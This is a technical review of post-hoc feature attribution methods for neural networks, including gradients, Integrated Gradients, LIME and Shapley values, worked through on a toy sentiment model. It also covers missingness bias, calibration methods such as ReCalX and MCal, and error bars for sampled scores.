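# Reliable post-hoc attribution for large neural networks

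## Attribution scores and the ways they can mislead

Post-hoc attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model after training, without changing the model. These techniques give each part of the input a number meant to measure how much it contributed to the output. People want such explanations because a neural network computes its output from millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why the model rejected a particular loan application.

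The idea reached deep networks through image classification. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranked the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score of a class such as "dog". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied its method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The high scores fell on a few spots that looked like lesions. Attribution can also expose a bad model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The words with the highest scores included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were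 in the atheism class.

Sometimes a person can look at the scores and see that they make sense, or that they reveal something absurd. Usually, though, nobody knows in advance which features a model uses, so the scores can't be checked against a known correct answer. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) observe in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the field has no consensus on what a correct explanation is, and that existing methods give inconsistent scores for the same model and input.

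### What goes in and what comes out

An attribution method takes a model $f$ and an input $x$ with $d$ features and returns a list of scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, one per feature, called the attribution. A feature is any unit that receives a score, such as a pixel, an image patch, a token (a word or a piece of one), a sentence or a column of a table. The model must output a single number, so for a classifier the user picks one class and uses the model's score for that class. In most methods, a positive attribution score means that the feature raised the output, and a negative score means that it lowered the output.

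Most methods also need a reference input $x'$, often called the baseline, which is a neutral input that stands for "feature absent". It is needed because a network takes inputs of a fixed form, so a pixel cannot simply be left out. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition and, for text, setting the vectors that represent the words to zero. Masking a feature means replacing its value with a neutral one, usually the value in $x'$. For a set $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the method masks all the others. Then $v$ of the full set is $f(x)$, and $v(\varnothing)$ is $f(x')$.

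Cost matters too, and the usual unit is the model call, one run of the model on one input.

To compare the methods, we can use a toy sentiment model that takes "not bad film" as input and returns a number, where anything above zero means a positive review. With no words as input, the output is 0. "Not" alone gives −0.2, "bad" alone gives −0.6, and the two together give 0.4. "Film" never changes the output. If "not" and "bad" acted separately, together they would give −0.8, so their combination adds 1.2. Nearly all of the comparison that follows depends on which word gets credit for that 1.2.

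### Five ways to compute a score

The plain gradient is the cheapest method. It measures how fast the output changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues justify using the gradient for attribution with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the network near $x$ by a linear function whose coefficients are the entries of the gradient. They keep only the magnitude of each coefficient. The computation takes one forward pass and one backward pass, the same procedure used to compute derivatives during training.

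Words do not change by tiny amounts, so we must extend the toy example to give it a gradient. Suppose $a$ and $b$ control how strongly "not" and "bad" are present, each ranging from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and the output is $-0.2a - 0.6b + 1.2ab$. This is the simplest formula that matches the four known outputs, although a real network may not follow it between them. For the full sentence, where $a = b = 1$, the gradient is 1.0 for "not" and 0.6 for "bad".

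A gradient can be zero even for a feature that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays constant. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero, so the model's only feature receives an attribution of zero, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 changed the output.

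Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input to the actual input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy example, both dials move together from 0 to 1. Along the way, the gradient for "not" is $-0.2 + 1.2\alpha$, which averages 0.4, and the gradient for "bad" is $-0.6 + 1.2\alpha$, which averages 0. The two scores add up to 0.4, the difference between the output for the full sentence and the output with nothing shown. In general, the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the gradient along a path gives the change in output between its ends.

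A computer replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of its proper value, while a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total and add points if it is off. This check detects only numerical error. It cannot detect an unsuitable reference input, for instance, because the scores sum correctly for any choice of $x'$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how that choice changes the scores for $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half when the reference is $(0,0)$, but gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1 when the reference is $(1,0)$.

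Leave-one-out, which image researchers call occlusion, needs no derivatives. It masks one feature, runs the model again and records the drop:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - v(\text{all features except } i)$$

Removing each of the $d$ input features in turn and measuring how the output changes takes $d + 1$ model calls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) covered parts of an image in this way to find which ones mattered for classification. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) erased single words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative scores, meaning that the model gave the correct label a higher likelihood without them. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive sentence, the word "bonehead" scored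 −0.82.

For "not bad film", masking "not" lowers the output from 0.4 to −0.6, so "not" scores 1.0. Masking "bad" lowers it to −0.2, so "bad" scores 0.6. The scores add up to 1.6, but the output differs from the reference by only 0.4, so leave-one-out does not satisfy completeness.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, masks many features at once. It draws random masks $z$, each a list of ones (shown) and zeros (masked), runs the model on every masked input and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. The fit minimises

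$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(v(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $D$ is the distance between the masked input and the original, so that inputs close to the original count for more, and $\Omega$ limits how many features may have a nonzero coefficient. Each mask costs one model call. In the paper's timing example, 5,000 masks took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network, took around ten minutes.

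The scores depend a good deal on the width $\sigma$ of the weighting. If we fit all eight masks of "not bad film" without the penalty $\Omega$, and halve a mask's weight for each missing word, "not" scores 0.6 and "bad" scores 0.2. If all masks count equally, the scores are 0.4 and 0, and if the weights fall off very steeply, the scores approach 1.0 and 0.6. With the halved weights, the linear model also predicts 0.27 for the full sentence instead of 0.4. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the model is highly non-linear even near the input, and they suggest reporting how well $g$ fits the sampled outputs.

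The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Starting from the fully masked input, one reveals the features one at a time in some order and notes how much the output changes when feature $i$ appears. The Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order:

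$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. The three words can be ordered in six ways. In three of these orders, "not" comes before "bad", so "not" contributes −0.2 and "bad" contributes 0.6. In the other three, "bad" comes first and contributes −0.6, and "not" then contributes 1.0. The averages are 0.4 for "not" and 0 for both "bad" and "film".

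Exact computation needs the output for every subset, $2^d$ model calls, which passes a million at twenty features. One cheaper route samples orders at random. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed another, KernelSHAP. They proved that a LIME-style regression returns exactly the Shapley values if it drops the penalty $\Omega$, covers all masks and gives a mask that shows $k$ features the weight

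$$\pi(k) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full mask, which forces the fitted model to match the real outputs there. With 15 features, a mask that shows one feature has a weight of about 0.067 and a mask that shows seven has about 0.00004, so nearly empty and nearly full masks dominate the fit. In practice, KernelSHAP samples a few of the $2^d$ masks. Each requires one model call, or one call per reference input if the user averages over several. Lundberg and Lee's earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), used decision trees to compare regression with sampling feature orders and found the regression estimates much more accurate.

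| Method | "not" | "bad" | Sum | Cost for $d$ features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | one forward run, one backward pass |
| Leave-one-out | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | $d+1$ model calls |
| LIME, weight halved per missing word | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | one call per mask, often thousands |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | usually 20 to 300 gradients |
| Shapley value, exact | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | $2^d$ model calls |
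| KernelSHAP, all masks | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | $2^d$ calls in full, one per mask when sampling |

### Why correct calculations disagree

Every row in the table is correct. Leave-one-out measures what happens when a word is deleted from the finished sentence, while the Shapley value measures how much the word adds, on average, as the sentence is filled in from nothing.

On its own, "not" contributes −0.2 and "bad" contributes −0.6, and together they add another 1.2. Deleting either word removes the whole 1.2, so leave-one-out credits the full amount to both, giving "not" −0.2 + 1.2 = 1.0 and "bad" −0.6 + 1.2 = 0.6. The Shapley value splits the 1.2 evenly, giving "not" −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4 and "bad" −0.6 + 0.6 = 0. Without the interaction, the two methods would agree. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a general version of this. Any method that satisfies completeness and linearity and gives zero to features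 the model ignores must equal the gradient times $(x - x')$ plus a remainder. Under a further smoothness condition on the method, the remainder can grow only with the curvature of the model, and it is zero for a linear model.

The zero for "bad" is the easiest score to misread. "Film" scores zero because the model ignores it, but "bad" scores zero because its effects of −0.6 in half the orders and +0.6 in the other half cancel out. Deleting "bad" from this sentence would turn a positive review into a negative one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) warns against inferring from a zero score that the model ignores a feature, and proves that scores from complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes in a feature.

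Lundberg and Lee show that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with three properties: the scores sum to the output, a feature absent from the input gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. Defenders of the Shapley value cite these properties, which are a good reason to use it for dividing credit but a weak reason to use it for predicting the effect of a deletion. None of the three concerns deletions from the full input, and leave-one-out measures that effect directly in two model calls.

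Axioms do not single out one method for all cases either. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with reference $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value, which limits the output. The Shapley value gives one half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed this case to compare the two methods, concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They also claimed that Integrated Gradients is unique, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report counterexamples to those claims in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Their four replacement theorems each single out Integrated Gradients under a different list of axioms and within a stated class of methods. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one instance of fitting a simple model to a complex one, where the user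 chooses the type of simple model, the distribution of masks and the measure of error. Changing any of these may change the scores, even if every computation is correct.

### Five sources of doubt

Even if the user has chosen a method and knows what it measures, the score can be untrustworthy for five reasons, each of which requires a different kind of guarantee.

The simplest problem is too few samples. A single random order of "not bad film" gives "not" a score of either 1.0 or −0.2, and "bad" either 0.6 or −0.6. Averaging over $M$ orders leaves a standard error of $0.6/\sqrt{M}$, which is 0.06 after a hundred orders. The estimate for "bad" will then be slightly above or below zero, and its sign is meaningless. Error bars or more model calls address this problem. The gradient and leave-one-out don't have it because they involve no random sampling.

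Attribution scores can also mislead because of how the model behaves on masked inputs. All the methods here except the plain gradient run the model on inputs that may be unlike anything in its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may drop after masking because the network has never seen such an input. Suppose the −0.2 for "not" alone arises this way, and that a model used to masked inputs would return 0. Then leave-one-out for "bad" falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the Shapley values move from 0.4 to 0.5 for "not" and from 0 to −0.1 for "bad". Sampling more orders would only estimate the wrong values more precisely. The relevant guarantee is calibration on masked inputs, which corrects the model's outputs when features are missing.

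Correlated features make this worse. Sarpong and Commey note that if two features always have equal values in the data, masking one creates a combination that never occurs. One can replace the masked value with a fixed reference value, values from other examples, or values that are likely given the unmasked features. The last two choices agree in general only if the features are independent.

A third doubt arises when people use an attribution to select a few important features and treat them as the reason for the prediction. "Not" has the highest score under every method in the table, but when it is the only word shown, the model returns −0.2, a negative review. Revealing "bad" as well changes the output to 0.4, so "not" alone is not enough to fix the prediction. Revealing "film" too leaves the output at 0.4. A stability certificate bounds how much, or how often, the prediction can change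 when more features are revealed. A logical proof of sufficiency covers a harder case, in which the hidden features may take any allowed value. Hiding "film" is harmless here, but that does not show that replacing it with a different word would always be harmless.

Small changes to the input can also change an attribution substantially while barely changing the prediction. In the one-variable network above, the gradient is 1 at $x = 0.99$ and 0 at $x = 1.01$, although the output differs by only 0.01. One common measure, which Sarpong and Commey call max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the attribution over all inputs within a distance $r$ of the original. Testing many nearby inputs gives a lower bound on this change, and a certificate of input robustness proves an upper bound. Such proofs are easier for a smoothed model, whose output averages the original model's outputs over random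 changes to the input, but the attribution then describes the smoothed model rather than the original.

Finally, attribution scores can change from one training run to another. Training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same reviews may produce a model that is just as accurate but in which "not" alone scores 0.1. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks which compute the same function receive the same attribution. Integrated Gradients meets that requirement, but the requirement doesn't apply to networks that compute different functions. Error bars from sampling, stability certificates and robustness certificates don't cover this variation either, because they all apply to a single trained model. A claim about the data or the training method, rather than about one model, therefore requires training several models and reporting how much the scores vary.

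Even with all five doubts settled, an attribution could still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what the model uses. For example, a rule could give the first word of every sentence a score of 1 and every other word 0. This rule needs no sampling or masked inputs, and its scores stay the same when the word vectors change slightly or the model is retrained, but they contain no information about any model. Similarly, always selecting the set of all features is perfectly stable but doesn't help explain the model's output.

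Faithfulness has to be tested separately, for example by deleting the top-ranked features or planting a known shortcut in the training data. The results of these tests can also be hard to interpret. When a heatmap highlights the background of a photograph, either the model relies on the background or the attribution is wrong, and the heatmap alone can't show which. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that separated errors in the model, errors in the attribution method, and side effects of altering the input.

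## Predictions on inputs with features removed

Masked inputs can distort attribution scores because they may be unlike anything in the training data. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) illustrates the problem with a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Painting the sky a uniform colour may drastically change the classifier's prediction, even if the sky plays no part in recognising a camel. Leave-one-out would then give the sky a high score.

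In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) masked the background of a photograph but left the car untouched, and the probability of the car's class fell to 0.003. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) report a similar failure on a brain scan. Their model found the tumour in the full image, but predicted "healthy" after they masked irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible.

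Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, called this effect missingness bias and measured it on 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They blacked out small square patches of each image and ran ResNet-50, a convolutional network that processes images by sliding filters across them. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with what remained visible.

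Text models have the same problem. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) imagine training BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never appears in the sentiment data. The model's output on that token therefore depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings, and so does every attribution score computed from that output.

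Sampling more masks does not help, because the error is in the outputs themselves. Write the output on a masked input as $v(S) = u(S) + b(S)$, where $u$ is what a model used to missing features would return and $b$ is the distortion. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and LIME without its penalty all compute a fixed weighted sum of outputs:

$$\phi_i = \sum_S a_i(S)\,v(S) = \sum_S a_i(S)\,u(S) + \sum_S a_i(S)\,b(S)$$

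Taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of the whole sum, including the last term. In the toy sentiment model, if the output for "not" alone is an artefact of masking, the Shapley value of "not" is still off by 0.1 after 10,000 random orders, even though the standard error is only 0.006 by then.

If $b$ depended only on the number of masked features, every Shapley value would shift by the same amount, so their ranking would not change. The crossword predictions suggest that $b$ also depends on which features are masked.

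### Ways of removing a feature

The most common way to remove part of an image is to fill it with a fixed colour, such as black or grey. Jain and colleagues also tried the average colour of the dataset, one random colour per image and a random colour for each pixel, and found much the same bias. The colour still affects the scores. When they ran LIME with eight fill colours, the top-ranked patches for ResNet-50 agreed little more than random selections would.

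Blurring keeps the original's colours and rough shapes, so blurred images look more like photographs. Blurring reduced the bias in ResNet-50 but did not remove it. However, it also hides less. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell the class of images they had completely blurred, so a feature may get a low score only because the model can still detect it.

Another approach is to fill the gap with plausible content, either sampled from data or generated by a second model to fit the surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen found that generated fills made images more realistic and attributions similarly accurate or more accurate on three benchmarks. The results were worse for text. Hase and colleagues removed 20, 50 or 80% of the words at random and compared the accuracy of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, across five removal methods. Averaging the predictions over replacement words drawn from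 a language model was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best alternative. This may be because a fluent replacement can change a sentence's meaning.

The two best methods in that comparison were inserting the mask token and changing the attention mask so that the network ignores the chosen words. Replacing word vectors with zeros, the reference input Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for text, was up to 10.45 points less accurate than inserting the mask token.

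Some models can process an input with features left out altogether. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a token and accepts any number of tokens, so it can run without the tokens for the unwanted patches. When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens this way, the transformer they tested usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class, even with large parts of the image missing. Part of this robustness comes from the architecture, since the transformer also did better than ResNet-50 when both received blacked-out patches.

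Dropping tokens may cause missingness bias, because a model trained on complete inputs may not have learned to handle incomplete ones. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) claims that it causes none, which is too strong as a general rule. Deleting words from the sequence left RoBERTa up to 4.72 points less accurate than changing the attention mask. Sridhar and colleagues found that using the built-in support for missing values in XGBoost, a decision-tree method, increased the bias on two of three medical tables.

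One can also train the model on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every training example, which raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points. But this produces a different model, so it doesn't help explain one already in use.

### Calibration

A cheaper approach leaves the network alone and corrects its probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, of all the inputs to which it gives a class probability of 0.8, 80% should belong to that class. In symbols, with $Y$ as the true label,

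$$P(Y = k \mid f(X)_k = p) = p$$

for every class $k$ and every probability $p$. This is a property of the model over many inputs, so nobody can check it on a single one. It does not imply accuracy either. If two classes are equally common, a model that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measure how far a model falls short with

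$$CE(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P_{Y \mid f(X)} \,\|\, f(X)\big)\Big]$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model gives two classes 0.88 and 0.12 on inputs where the true shares are 0.73 and 0.27, the error is about 0.08. They compute it separately for different masking levels, meaning the share of features that are masked.

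Their first theorem links this error to the importance of features across a dataset. Let $w(S)$ be the reduction in the model's average cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the true class, when it sees the features in $S$ instead of a fully masked input. Then

$$w(S) = D_{KL}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\varnothing) + I(f_S; Y) - CE(f_S)$$

Here $f_S$ is the output when only $S$ is visible. The first term compares the output on the fully masked input with the class frequencies $P_Y$. The second is the mutual information, which measures how much information the output contains about the label. The calibration error is subtracted, so a miscalibrated model makes $S$ look less useful than the information in its outputs justifies.

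For a single prediction, the theory is much weaker. Decker and colleagues compare the attribution $\phi$ with the attribution $\phi^*$ from a perfectly calibrated model, and prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\|\phi - \phi^*\|_2^2 \le 2\,CE_{\max} + \sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$$

where $CE_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error over all feature sets. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the left side can never exceed 4. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at that confidence level, even for a perfectly calibrated model, and the case for calibration has to rest on experiments.

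### How ReCalX works

ReCalX, the method that Decker and colleagues propose, builds on temperature scaling. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$:

$$f(x;T)_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. The standard version fits one temperature on complete inputs. ReCalX fits a separate temperature for each range of masking levels:

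1. Choose the way of masking that the attribution method will use, and divide the masking levels from 0 to 100% into equal bins.
2. Take 200 labelled examples that were not in the training set and mask each one at random ten times per bin, which gives 2,000 masked inputs per bin.
3. For each bin, find the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy loss against the true labels.
4. When explaining a prediction, check what share of the features is masked, divide the logits by the matching temperature and pass the resulting probabilities to LIME, KernelSHAP or leave-one-out.

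The adjustment thus depends on how much is masked, but not on which features are masked or which input they come from. It doesn't change the network's weights or the order of the classes for each input, so the predicted class stays the same. No information is lost, because anyone who knows the temperature can reverse the division.

Suppose a two-class model gives the full input a probability of 0.95, and returns logits of 2 and 0 when one feature is masked. Softmax turns these into a probability of 0.88, so leave-one-out gives the feature a score of 0.07. If the logits are divided by a temperature of 2 for this masking level, they become 1 and 0, the probability drops to 0.73 and the score rises to 0.22. The feature looks three times as important, although the network computed the same logits. A temperature of 0.5 would give a probability of 0.98 and a score of −0.03, which reverses the sign.

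In this example, the probability for the full input stays at 0.95. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method, in which the lowest of ten bins includes the full input, so the probability for the full input can change too.

With two classes, ReCalX can change the sizes of leave-one-out scores but not their ranking, because every masked input has the same masking level and therefore the same temperature. The ranking can change with more classes, or with methods such as LIME and the Shapley value that combine different masking levels.

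### Calibration error and explanation quality

Decker and colleagues tested four image models on ImageNet: ResNet50, DenseNet121 (another convolutional network), a vision transformer (ViT) and SigLIP, which classifies images by matching them to text. They estimated each calibration error on at least 5,000 new samples. The table gives the largest error across masking levels.

| Model and masking | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
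|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, zero fill | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121, zero fill | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT, zero fill | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP, zero fill | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| ResNet50, blur | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet121, blur | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| ViT, blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP, blur | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

A single temperature fitted on complete images made the vision transformer worse under both kinds of masking. The error usually grew as masking increased, but ResNet50 was worst at low masking levels, which is a good reason to fit a separate temperature for each level.

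They also tested two kinds of network on four tabular datasets, replacing masked values with the column average. ReCalX reduced the largest error by 75 to 92% in six of the eight cases. The weakest result was on a credit dataset, where one network's error fell only from 0.083 to 0.077.

The gains in explanation quality were smaller. Decker and colleagues measured how much the attributions for 200 ImageNet images changed when they altered the input slightly. On the vision transformer, ReCalX reduced the average change from 1.50 to 1.16 for LIME with zero fill, but only from 1.63 to 1.57 for KernelSHAP with blur. ReCalX did better in every comparison, but attributions that change less are not necessarily more faithful.

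A more direct test is to remove the top-ranked features and retrain the model. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features increased the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original one. These rankings averaged Shapley values over 1,000 examples, so the results are better evidence that the method finds important features across a dataset than that it explains individual predictions.

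The earlier version compared attributions with image regions that people considered important. For DenseNet, the rank correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240 for Shapley values and from 0.193 to 0.210 for LIME. The share of positive scores inside a box around the object rose from 36% to 38% for Shapley values. An attribution scores higher on both measures when it highlights the object, even if the model relies on the background.

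### What calibration cannot fix

ReCalX cannot correct a wrong class. If a network mistakes a partly masked flatworm for a crossword puzzle, a higher temperature makes it less confident, but "crossword puzzle" still comes first. Sridhar and colleagues address this with MCal, which replaces the temperature with a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

This can change the predicted class. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output on a masked input matches the class the model predicted for the complete input, whereas ReCalX uses the true label.

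They measured how much masking shifted the frequencies of the predicted classes on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables. They report that MCal reduced this shift more than temperature scaling did, and often more than retraining. The comparison with temperature scaling is uneven, because the measure counts only predicted classes and temperature scaling never changes them. The advantage over retraining depends on fitting a separate correction for each masking level, since a single MCal correction typically did worse. MCal also has $m^2 + m$ parameters for $m$ classes, about a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so it can overfit when examples are few.

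Neither method determines which way of masking is right. In the worked example, suppose zero fill hides the feature completely and gives a calibrated probability of 0.73. Blurring the same feature might leave its outline visible, so the model is right more often and the calibrated probability is 0.90. The feature's score is then 0.22 with zero fill and 0.05 with blur, even though both probabilities are calibrated.

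The theory of Decker and colleagues also depends on how inputs are masked. Under perfect calibration, $w(S)$ equals the mutual information between the label and the model's output on masked inputs, and this amount can change with the masking method. Calibration also doesn't require the model to use the features that remain. If a model with two equally common classes output 0.5 on every masked input, it would be calibrated on those inputs, but leave-one-out would give every feature of the example the same score, 0.45. Anyone who reports calibrated scores should therefore name the masking method. Repeating the calculation with a second method and newly fitted temperatures shows how much the scores depend on that choice.

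## Error bars for scores estimated by sampling

LIME and sampled Shapley values can change when a user repeats the calculation on the same input with the same settings. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 runs of LIME on one random forest prediction from a breast cancer dataset. Each run used 1,000 random variations of the input and selected five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and the other two varied between runs.

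Neither the model nor the input changed, so the variation came from the explanation method. *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI* (Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos, 2026) names two sources of this variation. Many methods fill masked features with values from other, randomly selected examples (the background data), and they run the model on only a random sample of the possible masks or feature orders.

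### The standard error of a Shapley estimate

A random order of "not bad film" gives "not" a contribution of −0.2 or 1.0, depending on whether it comes before or after "bad". Both lie 0.6 from the mean of 0.4, so the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.6. A sampled Shapley value is the average contribution over $M$ independent orders. If $\Delta^{(m)}$ is the contribution in order $m$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{Var}\big(\Delta^{(m)}\big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{M}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}$$

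An average of many independent draws is approximately normal, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. After 100 orders, this gives about 0.4 ± 0.12. In practice $\sigma$ is unknown, so the user substitutes the standard deviation of the sampled contributions. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many orders.

Often the user mainly wants to know which of two features matters more. The contribution of "not" minus that of "bad" is −0.8 when "not" comes first and 1.6 when "bad" comes first. The mean difference is 0.4 and its standard deviation is 1.2. An interval centred on 0.4 excludes zero once

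$$M > \left(\frac{1.96 \times 1.2}{0.4}\right)^2 \approx 34.6$$

so it takes 35 orders. Even then, the estimated difference falls below 0.4 about half the time, and the interval includes zero again. An 80% chance of separating the two words takes about 71 orders.

The two contributions always add up to 0.4, so whenever one is too high, the other is too low by the same amount. Combining their error bars as if they were independent would understate the standard deviation of the difference, giving $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.85$, and wrongly suggest that 18 orders were enough. It is safer to calculate the difference within each order and use the standard deviation of those differences.

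Some of this error is easy to avoid. If we pair each order with its reverse, "not" comes first in one and "bad" comes first in the other, so a single pair gives exactly 0.4 and 0. This works because the only interaction in the example involves two words. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that KernelSHAP similarly accounts for all two-feature interactions, with no extra computation, if we sample each mask together with its opposite, which shows exactly the features that the first mask hides. Interactions among three or more features can still cause sampling error. The standard error should count each pair as one observation, because the two halves of a pair are not independent.

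KernelSHAP estimates all the scores in one regression, so its standard errors come from a matrix formula that holds for large samples. *Shapley Values* (2025) compared this formula with the actual spread over repeated runs and found close agreement from 256 samples onwards, though only in one example. If the sampling never repeats a mask, the usual formulas overestimate the error, because no error remains once every mask has been sampled. For this case, *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes two bootstrap methods, which estimate the error by resampling.

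An attribution contains many scores. If each of 20 features has its own 95% interval, on average one interval will miss its target. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted 5% chance of a miss among the 20 intervals, which widens each from 1.96 to about 3.02 standard errors on either side of the estimate. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses lower bounds that hold for all Shapley values at once. It selects examples or reasoning steps until their lower bounds add up to a chosen total.

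### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, showed how to get an interval for every score from a single run. They treat the linear model in LIME or KernelSHAP as a Bayesian regression. For a mask $z$,

$$v(z) = \phi^\top z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right)$$

$$\phi \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \text{Inv-}\chi^2(n_0, \sigma_0^2)$$

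In the first line, the model's output is a weighted sum of the visible features plus an error, which may be larger for masks with a low weight $\pi(z)$. BayesLIME uses LIME's mask weights and BayesSHAP uses KernelSHAP's. The second line is the prior, the assumption made before running the model on any mask. It makes scores near zero more likely than large ones, and it gives the error variance a starting value $\sigma_0^2$ that counts for as much as $n_0$ observations. Slack and colleagues set both $\sigma_0^2$ and $n_0$ to one millionth, so the prior on the error variance has almost no influence.

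Put the masks in the rows of a matrix $Z$, their weights on the diagonal of $W$ and the model's outputs in $y$. The updated scores are

$$\hat\phi = V Z^\top W y, \qquad V = (Z^\top W Z + I)^{-1}$$

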